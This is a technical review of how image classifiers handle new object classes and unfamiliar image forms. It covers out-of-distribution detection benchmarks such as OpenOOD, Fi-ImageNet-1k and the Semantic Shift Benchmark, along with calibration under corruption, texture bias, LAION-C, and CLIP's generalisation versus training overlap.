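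Overlap between the outliers and the test images can also inflate results. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both. Zhang and colleagues removed this overlap in version 1.5 because, they noted, it had turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. With separate classes, outlier exposure still helped on CIFAR-10. They also tested it on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with the other 800 classes as outliers. Compared with using the largest softmax probability after ordinary training, it raised near AUROC from 0.833 to 0.848 but lowered far AUROC from 0.901 to 0.890. They did not test outlier exposure on the full ImageNet because they could not easily find non-overlapping outliers. Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate on altered images of known classes.

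Another option is to train an explicit "other" class, so that novelty no longer has to show up as uncertainty between dog, wolf and horse, but the examples for this class are hard to choose. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", and tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in "other".

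### Results on large benchmarks

OpenOOD v1.5 compares about 40 methods on the same networks and test images. The table gives AUROCs for the scores described above, for OpenMax and for outlier exposure. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
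| Largest logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| OpenMax | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
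| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | not run | not run |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case. ASH has the highest AUROCs on ImageNet and the lowest on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, its AUROC is higher than that of the largest softmax probability by 0.105 for far images but only by 0.022 for near ones. Nearest-neighbour distance, ViM and OpenMax all do better than softmax on far images but worse on near ones. The more elaborate scores therefore mainly help with far images.

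Even the good results depend on the network. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the same kind of ImageNet test on Swin-T, a transformer (an architecture that relates parts of an image to one another). ASH averaged an AUROC of 0.454 on Swin-T, worse than chance, while the largest softmax probability reached 0.825. One likely reason is that ASH was designed for features that ReLU has made non-negative, whereas Swin-T's features can be negative.

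The network also affects which family of scores works best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, grouped new images as near, middle or far by how similar in meaning they were to the known classes. On convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patches, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest for near images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew. On transformers, the best scores were mostly ones that, like ViM, measure how much of an image's features lies outside the usual directions of variation. A score that wins a benchmark on one network may therefore detect new objects poorly on another.

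In the newest results, collections of new images vary more widely in difficulty than before. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The figures below are for EVA02-L, the most accurate of these classifiers, and give the FPR at 95 (here, the share of new images accepted) of the best score on each collection.

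| New images | Best FPR at 95 |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 5.8% |
| NINCO, checked to contain no ImageNet class | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard, classes close to ImageNet's | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic because a developer can't choose the best score for each kind of new object after seeing the results. Some of the older collections contain a few images of known classes, which makes the detectors look worse than they are.

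The last collection comes from mistakes in ImageNet. The researchers examined 2,597 test images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet class. They kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the thousand classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. People had already mistaken these objects for known classes, so the set is difficult by design. ImageNet's training images may well contain similar mistakes. If so, the networks have partly learned to treat such objects as known classes. The 65% is therefore a poor guide to how often a detector would miss an aeroplane.

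### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't solve the underlying problem. Feature-based scores measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which known class is right. But a new object can have features similar to those of the training images and get a confident label, and the network can be unsure about a known image that fits several classes.

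They illustrate this with a network trained on the CIFAR-10 classes aeroplane, cat and truck. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. In this report's terms, the dog is a partially known input, so the example is weaker evidence about never-seen inputs.

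In another example, closer to the aeroplane, they trained LeNet-5, a small early network, to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled the dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. This is an extreme case, because a network that learns only two classes may need very few features. They found a similar problem on ImageNet, where the logit-based scores hardly separated striped textures from known images.

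Tests of 14 networks used three collections of new images: textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains other everyday objects. With the threshold set to accept 95% of images from known classes, the largest softmax probability also accepted an average of 66.5% of the new images (its FPR at 95). The largest logit, energy and entropy each averaged over 60%.

To measure how much of the feature-based scores' error comes from the features and how much from the score, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to separate the features of known images from those of new ones. It had labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. They counted the oracle's errors on held-out images as error that no feature-based score could remove.

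The oracle is only an approximate limit. A linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would capture, so a better detector is possible in principle. But the oracle may have learned quirks of a particular collection, such as its photographic style, that would not help detect other new objects.

Much of the error came from the score. For each collection of new images, the researchers found the directions in feature space that were most useful for detecting those images and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, and for the transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. The network often had the information needed to detect a new object, but there was no way to tell which features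 the score should use before seeing the object.

Combining scores did not reliably help. Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores improved detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on the other collections, and ViM's results were also inconsistent.

Modelling the known images more accurately may not help either, because a good description of them contains no information about the new ones. Suppose a single feature averages 0 for known images and 2 for new ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A perfect model of the known images treats values far from 0 in either direction as new, and reaches an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that treats only high values as new reaches 0.92, but choosing it requires knowing on which side the new images lie. Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features. Detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as they made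 the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance less accurate, by moving it towards one that treats all features alike.

### Distant objects and pretraining

The objection shows that no score can guarantee detection, but a detector without a guarantee may still be useful. The AUROC of 0.957 for far images and the 1.2% of plants accepted are good results, and both come from methods that Li and colleagues would call misdirected. Their figure of over 60% also covers only logit-based scores, while most of the best results in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests came from feature-based ones. Plain Mahalanobis distance was among the worst scores in OpenOOD's ImageNet test, but its newer variants gave the lowest FPR at 95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k for six of the eight networks.

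Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on a larger and more varied collection of images also helps. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest logit had an FPR at 95 of 80% with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, and 45% with the largest version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large set of unlabelled images. Across 54 networks, those that classified ImageNet more accurately were generally also better at detecting new objects.

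Part of this improvement may come from networks having already seen the "new" objects during pretraining. ImageNet-OOD and SSB-hard use images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection on which many networks are pretrained. Li and colleagues found a sudden jump in detection of ImageNet-OOD among such networks, with almost no change in their accuracy on the known classes. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K, so its 33.1% on SSB-hard may understate how often it would accept objects that were new to it. Such pretraining can help a developer if the objects that turn up in use were in the pretraining images, but good results on these test sets are weak evidence that a network will detect objects that were not.

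Larger models and more pretraining data have not solved the problem on the hardest images. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best FPR at 95 was 80.2% for ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and still 64.4% for DINOv3-7B (6.7 billion parameters, pretrained on about 1.7 billion images). In Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error was above 5% even with the largest DINOv2, and the best available score did clearly worse than the oracle. Choosing the features with hindsight again closed much of that gap.

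## Known objects in an unfamiliar form

A good classifier should recognise a dog in a line drawing, in fog, from above, on a kitchen worktop or half hidden by a fence. These are all covariate shifts, and each can cause the classifier to mislabel the dog.

### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts the class in the training images but stops predicting it when circumstances change. If most wolves in the training images stand in snow, snow is a shortcut to "wolf". Fur is a less obvious shortcut because it is part of the animal, but a classifier that depends on fur will be less reliable on a drawing.

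Cross-entropy training encourages such dependence. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. Once snow and fur have raised the probability of "wolf" to 0.99, the magnitude is only 0.01, so training does little to make the model also use the animal's outline.

Suppose the dog photograph's logits of 4 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for horse come from two cues. The outline adds 1 to the dog logit, and the fur adds 3 to dog and 1 to wolf. A line drawing keeps the outline but not the fur, so its logits are 1, 0 and 0. The classifier still answers "dog", but with a probability of 0.58 instead of 0.94. If the original dog is photographed in snow, and snow adds 6 to the wolf logit, the logits become 4, 7 and 0, and the classifier answers "wolf" with a probability of 0.95. Losing a cue tends to lower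 the top probability, but a misleading cue can produce a wrong answer with a high probability. Any threshold on the top probability that accepts the original photograph would also accept the one in snow.

In the classic experiment on texture, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) used pictures whose shape and texture point to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either class, people classified by shape about 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet only 22%. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte explains the texture bias by pointing out that far more pixels carry information about an object's texture than about its boundary, and that a network's first layers detect small local patterns.

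Backgrounds can mislead classifiers in the same way. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. By choosing the most misleading background for each object, they made a classifier fail on up to 87.5% of images whose objects it otherwise recognised. This is a worst case, since backgrounds aren't chosen this way in ordinary use. They also found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

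### The older test sets

Three collections from the years when most classifiers learned from ImageNet alone set the terms of this research. Each changes something different.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by using software to add noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage, such as heavy JPEG compression, to ImageNet's test photographs. They used 15 main corruptions, each at five intensities. Because every photograph exists in a clean and a damaged version, any loss of accuracy must come from the damage and not from objects that are harder to recognize.

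ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), contains paintings, sculptures, embroidery, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified about 8% of ordinary photographs from these classes and 64% of the renditions.

For ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects at home, with instructions on how to turn the object, where to put it and where to stand. A chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on ImageNet. The photographs have no defects and people name the objects easily, so ObjectNet is perhaps the most informative of the three for anyone who wants to use a classifier outside a laboratory.

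### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

A wrong label does less harm if the classifier also reports low confidence. Whether it does so reliably is a matter of calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, of all the images labelled with a probability of 0.8, about 80% have the correct label. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the images into groups of similar confidence and averages the mismatch:

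expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of images in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Suppose a classifier labels clean photographs with an average confidence of 0.94 and gets 92% right, for a calibration error of about 0.02. On blurred copies, it gives half of the images a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60% of those right. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.6 and gets 40% right. The calibration error is now 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. Average confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.75, but accuracy fell much further, from 92% to 50%. If someone accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, a sensible rule on the clean images, four in every ten accepted answers on the blurred copies will be wrong.

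In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested a range of methods for estimating uncertainty on images with increasingly strong corruption. With every method, both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse as the corruption increased. Good calibration on clean images did not reliably predict good calibration on corrupted ones.

One of the methods was temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number chosen on ordinary validation images. It worked well on clean and slightly corrupted images but fell behind as the corruption increased, because a number that corrects a mismatch of 0.02 is too weak for one of 0.25. A number strong enough for blurred images would make the classifier's confidence far too low on clear ones. Deep ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, held up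 best on most measures. Each network must run on every image, so an ensemble of five needs about five times as much computation as a single network.

This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that predictions drift towards the classes' shares of the training labels as images become less familiar. With three equally common classes, confidence would eventually fall to one third, but accuracy can drop sharply well before confidence gets that low.

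Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image classifiers of the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less than that of older networks when the distribution of images changed. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the improvement, so the architecture probably matters too.

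### LAION-C and web-scale training

Many current networks learn from hundreds of millions or billions of lightly filtered web images, including many that are blurry, grainy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how such networks handle unfamiliar inputs. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and easily found pictures that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions.

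They designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web and applied each at five intensities. The photographs come from 285 ImageNet classes, merged into 16 broad ones such as dog, boat and fruit, with 273 photographs in each. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of a very large vision transformer pretrained on two billion web images and then further trained on ImageNet. The "after" column gives its accuracy after it also trained on about 336,000 images with exactly these distortions, and the last column shows the share of its errors that this extra training removed.

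| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% | 65% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as bent vertical line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% | 87% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips and colour channels, adds horizontal lines | 69.8% | 96.8% | 89% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of grid cells in a checkerboard pattern | 88.2% | 97.8% | 81% |
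| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% | 71% |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other images | 24.6% | 67.4% | 57% |

On undistorted photographs, the network was right 99.8% of the time before this extra training and 99.2% after it. The distortions greatly reduced its accuracy, but for at least five of the six, this was mostly because they were unfamiliar. The images still contained the information needed for a correct answer. The network still misclassified a third of the images with stickers after training, and in some of those the stickers may hide too much of the object.

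Li, Klein and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence that the distortions are new to these networks. First, across their 58 networks, accuracy was lower and more varied on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. This is fairly weak evidence, since a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. Second, they compared the features of the image collections using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of features are in their averages and spread. The distance from LAION's images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

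The same researchers tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw a distorted image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a cash bonus for good scores. The best network far outperformed the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard. The two did about equally well on the other distortions, although people beat every network on the strongest vertical lines. In earlier studies of this kind, people had beaten networks by a wide margin.

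The researchers picked the best network and the best person separately for each distortion, from 58 networks and 19 people who completed only about 600 trials each. This inflates both scores. The comparison shows what the strongest networks can do, but a developer who has to choose one network in advance should expect somewhat worse performance.

High accuracy also doesn't mean that networks see as people do. To check this, the researchers measured error consistency, which is the agreement between two observers beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

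κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each right on 80% of images and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. In that case κ is 0, and it would be 1 if they were wrong on exactly the same images. Between people and networks, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4. A κ of 0.4 would raise the agreement in this example only from 68% to 81%. The researchers infer that the best networks use many cues, probably including background pixels.

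### Recognition by shape alone

Silhouettes remove colour, texture and background together, whereas LAION-C mostly leaves these cues intact. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of people with more than 200 networks in the journal *iScience*. According to the Swiss news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026), the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. A third version filled the picture with many small copies of objects, which preserved their inner details but destroyed the overall outline.

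The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. None fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions.

*200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) presents the result as a structural problem that more data or larger networks will not fix. Such a comparison cannot support so strong a claim. If most of the 200 networks learned from similar photographs, in which texture nearly always accompanies the right label, their shared weakness could come from their data. Voss also mentions this explanation and a possible remedy, training on synthetic objects whose shape comes before their texture.

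Experiments with broken outlines suggest that the amount of training data does matter. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which 50 people and 1,038 networks had to recognize objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. Some pictures showed only scattered fragments of the object's outline. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* reports that people remained highly accurate even when the outline was very fragmented, while most networks were near chance. Only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance.

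Some of the fragments were short strokes that followed the direction of the outline, and others had no direction. People did better with the strokes, which they could join up in their minds. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) found that networks with the same advantage were better at the task overall, and that the advantage grew with the size of the training set. Training a network to join up outlines also made it rely much more on shape when shape and texture conflicted. Networks therefore seem able to learn global shape, but they learn it very slowly from ordinary photographs.

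Unusual viewpoints also make an object harder to recognize, since its outline changes as it turns. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used computer models of objects to create 120,000 pictures from many angles, with the texture of one object on the shape of another. When only the outer contour conveyed the shape, five leading networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, while people identified the shape in 87%.

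The tests differed, because the researchers asked people to name the shape or the texture but recorded the probability that networks assigned to each. But even if either answer counted as correct, the networks would have scored only about 61%. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* puts their texture bias at 44%, meaning that texture accounted for 44% of the answers that matched either shape or texture, compared with 78% for ResNet-50 in 2019. The pictures differ too much for a strict comparison, but the leading networks' problem now seems to be more a difficulty in recognising shape than a preference for texture.

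This helps reconcile the results on silhouettes with those on LAION-C. A photograph covered in circles and stars still shows patches of fur and grass between them, and a network can combine many such patches, perhaps better than a person can in 2.5 seconds. A silhouette has no such patches, and a line drawing of a dog falls in between, since it has inner lines for the eyes and ears but no fur.

### Augmentation

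The most direct remedy is augmentation, which means altering the training images while keeping their labels. If the training set includes images of dogs that have been blurred, recoloured or repainted in the style of various artists, fur and colour predict the label less reliably, and outlines become more useful.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this by repainting ImageNet with the textures of randomly chosen paintings. A ResNet-50 trained on the result classified images by shape rather than texture in 81% of its decisions, up from 22%. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues combined the augmentation methods AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, and DeepAugment, which passes images through a network with randomly disturbed weights. Together, these raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R from 36% to 47%, with almost no change on ordinary photographs.

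Augmentation can raise accuracy substantially when the developer knows the test distortions in advance. In the "after" column of the LAION-C table, average accuracy over the six distortions is 88%, up from 57%. Li, Klein and colleagues warn that the network probably achieved this with features that no person would use. They advise against training on LAION-C except for analysis, because that would spoil it as a test.

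It is less clear how much augmentation helps with changes the developer did not foresee. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that augmentations that did well on ImageNet-C did so in large part because they resembled its corruptions. Outlier exposure has the same weakness with new objects. Test-time adaptation is designed to avoid guessing the changes in advance by adjusting the network to the images it receives in use.

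### Broad pretraining and the objection from overlap

Pretraining on web images has produced much larger gains than augmentation. The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, a network that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. They compared it with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
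|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet (odd positions and places) | 32.6% | 72.3% |

Such a jump seems to come from the variety of web images, since more images alone do not produce it. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has roughly ten times as many images as ImageNet but similar photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by only about one percentage point.

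But CLIP's varied training data may have included the forms it was tested on. If CLIP trained on thousands of drawings of dogs, a drawing of a dog is not an unfamiliar form for it, and its 88.9% score is weak evidence of how it would handle a form that was new to it. Li, Klein and colleagues raise this objection themselves and cite evidence that test sets based on artistic style overlap with LAION-400M.

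Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the objection in *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?* For each common test set, they removed the LAION images most similar to it until the remaining images were no closer to the test set than ImageNet's training images are. They then retrained CLIP from scratch. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images cannot be the main explanation for CLIP's accuracy.

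Removing the drawings that look most like the test drawings still leaves many others in the training set, and a network could learn from those what drawings are like in general. In a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), the group therefore sorted the web images into natural photographs and renditions, and trained CLIP on each kind separately. A significant part of CLIP's advantage disappeared. They concluded that web-scale training had made generalisation look better than it was, and that generalising from photographs to an unseen style was still unsolved.

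The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. CLIP can recognise a drawing of a dog without having been trained on that drawing or one very like it, but it does seem to need some drawings in its training data. This ability is weaker than the table implies, but still well beyond memorising.

LAION-C is a separate test that uses distortions rare or absent on the web. Without any training on these distortions, the large transformer in the table averaged 57% accuracy, about nine times the rate of guessing, so some of what it had learned carried over to new conditions. Training on the distortions then removed most of its remaining errors, which shows that familiarity still made a large difference, even for a network already trained on two billion images.

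Temple University (2025) describes an experiment in which 3- to 5-year-olds identified objects in pictures shown for as little as a tenth of a second. The children outperformed the best available vision models, except for some that had received more visual experience than a human could ever have.

For a developer, the overlap matters only if the classifier will be used on kinds of changes that are missing from the web. A phone app that identifies dogs will mostly get images with blur, bad light or odd angles, and the occasional cartoon. These are all common online, so a broadly pretrained network is a sound choice whether or not it "truly" generalises. But few pictures exist anywhere of a fault in a new type of ultrasound scanner, so a high score on ImageNet-R gives little reason to trust the classifier's labels, or its confidence in them, when the fault appears.

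## New classes that resemble known ones

A classifier trained on photographs of dogs, wolves and horses has no correct label for a coyote. A coyote is much harder to reject than an aeroplane because it looks much like the dogs and wolves in the training set. A line drawing of a dog looks unlike the training photographs, but "dog" is still the right label.

### How shared features hide a new class

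Suppose a classifier has the classes dog, wolf and horse. A canine body adds 2 to both the dog and wolf logits, and a grey coat and a heavy build each add 1 to the wolf logit. A wolf then gets logits of 2 for dog, 4 for wolf and 0 for horse, which gives "wolf" a probability of 0.87. An aeroplane has none of these features, so its logits are all 0 and each class gets a probability of one third. A coyote has the canine body and grey coat but a lighter build, so its logits are 2, 3 and 0, and "wolf" gets a probability of 0.71.

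A threshold of 0.5 on the top probability easily rejects the aeroplane. But a wolf standing in tall grass that hides its build gets exactly the same logits as the coyote, so no threshold can reject the coyote and keep that wolf. The coyote's narrow muzzle and large ears could distinguish it from a wolf, but a network trained only to separate dogs, wolves and horses may have no feature for either trait.

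*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for a linear classifier, assuming that the images of each class scatter evenly around a class average. After training, the classifier responds only to directions in which the averages of the known classes differ from one another. With three classes there are at most two such directions, however many numbers describe an image. If a new class differs from a known one only in other directions, the classifier's outputs for the two have the same distribution, so no score computed from those outputs can distinguish them.

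Their extension to non-linear networks needs stronger assumptions but reaches the same conclusion, which they illustrate with dogs. ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds, so a network trained on it needs features for ears and coats, which also help to detect a new breed. CIFAR-10 has one class for all dogs, so a network trained on it gains little from such features, and Long and colleagues consider it inappropriate to test whether it detects a new breed. In their experiments, how the new images differed from the known ones mattered more than the choice of detection method.

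### The familiarity trap

*From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confuse new classes with similar known ones at high confidence. The familiarity hypothesis would predict this, since a close relative of a known class lacks few of the familiar features whose absence marks an aeroplane as new.

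One study measured how much resemblance matters using iNat2021, which contains 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. It trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, then tested both on new species at seven distances from the known ones. For the bird networks, a new species at distance one belongs to the same genus as some known bird. At distance two, the closest known bird shares only its family, at three only its order, and at four only the class of birds. The new species at distances five and six are other animals, and those at seven are plants and fungi. The networks started from random weights, so no earlier training could have included the new species.

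At one step, the largest logit reached an AUROC of only 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. For birds, this means that a random known bird had a higher largest logit than a random new bird of a known genus only about two times in three. Averaging five networks raised the figures slightly, to 0.701 and 0.780. Detection improved greatly with distance up to six steps, then dipped at seven. The researchers suggest this is because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, which makes them partly familiar.

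The experiment also supports the point about labels. Networks trained to name only the genus reached 0.760 on new birds two steps away, those trained on families reached 0.774 at three steps, and those trained on orders reached 0.732 at four. Networks trained on species did better at each distance, even though the task didn't require them to tell species apart.

The supplement to *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* shows eight new birds that a network mistook for known species of the same genus. Its confidence in the wrong species ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. These are hand-picked failures, but they show that a network can confidently mistake a new species for a close relative.

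Moths show a similar pattern under more practical conditions. In *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) compared 38 methods on classifiers for the moths of three regions. For north-eastern North America, with 2,497 known species, using the largest softmax probability as the detection score gave an AUROC of 0.867 on new moths from the same area, 0.936 on moths from Australia and 0.943 on other insects and spiders. The new local moths are more often close relatives of the known ones, and they are the ones a biologist searching for undescribed species most needs to find.

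The two studies differ on which score works best for close relatives. Lang and colleagues found that the largest logit worked better than nearest-neighbour distance or disagreement among several networks. In the North American moth test, the largest logit scored 0.738, far below the largest softmax probability. These two scores performed almost equally in the Central American test, where the classifier had 636 known species and far fewer training images. A developer therefore can't choose a score just from knowing that the new classes will resemble the old ones.

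Training a classifier with carefully chosen outliers, which are examples of what to reject, can help it detect new species. Chen and colleagues trained the Central American classifier with images of 4,000 other moth species as outliers, which raised the best AUROC on new local moths from 0.868 to 0.900. When they used images of everyday objects instead, the AUROC was 0.853. The gain from the extra moths was much smaller in North America, and in Western Europe they didn't improve on the best simple score. Still, a biologist can often guess which related species might turn up, so outliers are easier to choose here than for a general-purpose classifier.

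### The Semantic Shift Benchmark and the link with accuracy

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to reject new ones better. Across several small test collections, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

The simplest detector uses the classifier's largest softmax probability. On a test with 20 known and 180 new classes, its published AUROC was 0.577, and longer training, stronger augmentation and slightly softened labels raised this to 0.827. ARPL+CS, a more elaborate method designed for new classes, had a published AUROC of 0.782 and reached 0.825 with similar improvements to its training. Much of its apparent advantage had come from comparison with a poorly trained baseline.

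Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier that generalises better should also be better calibrated, so its low confidence should be a more useful warning. But calibration concerns images of known classes, so the argument makes the correlation plausible without showing that it must hold for a new class such as coyotes.

They also built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which tests whether a classifier detects a new class rather than a change of camera or style. For birds, cars and aircraft, they sorted the new classes by how many labelled visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, each shared with a known class. For ImageNet, they used distances in its tree of categories to choose 1,000 nearer new classes, which form the SSB-hard collection mentioned earlier, and 1,000 more distant ones. The table gives AUROCs for the largest logit with a ResNet-50.

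| Known classes | Accuracy on known classes | Easier new classes | Harder new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 86.2% | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| 98 car models | 97.1% | 0.940 | 0.822 |
| 50 aircraft variants | 91.7% | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 78.8% | 0.787 | 0.728 |

Resemblance mattered much more than the number of new classes. On ImageNet, going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen new classes lowered AUROC by about 0.006, while AUROC was 0.05 to 0.06 lower on the harder group than on the easier one. The ImageNet groups are based on a class's total distance to all thousand known classes, so a new class that is very close to one known class but far from the rest could count as easy, even though it is just the kind that should fall into the familiarity trap. Lang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distance to the nearest known class.

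On ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and rejection of new ones was weaker, at 0.88 for the harder new classes and 0.63 for the easier ones. Among five ResNets of different sizes, the correlation was almost perfect. A vision transformer didn't fit the trend, but it had already trained on some of the classes meant to be new.

Later work shows that the correlation depends on where the extra accuracy comes from. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the architecture and training images fixed and varied only the training method. They tested 56 ResNet-50 networks with 21 scores on eight collections of new images, including SSB-hard. Among networks no more accurate than the standard one (76.2%), the more accurate ones tended to be better at detecting new images, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among networks more accurate than the standard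 one, the correlation was −0.08. Many of the less accurate networks were trained on images altered to fool them, so even the positive correlation may not apply to ordinary networks.

A correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, so higher accuracy itself does little harm, but some techniques that raise accuracy do. Krumpl and colleagues found that heavy use of methods such as Mixup squeezed the features together and narrowed the range of the largest logits, so known and new images overlapped more. Scores that rely on the logits or on particular activation patterns worsened most.

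This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that the more accurate of their 54 networks were generally better detectors, because those networks also differed in architecture and pretraining. A larger network or more varied training images can supply features that distinguish a coyote from a wolf, whereas a training technique may raise accuracy without adding such features.

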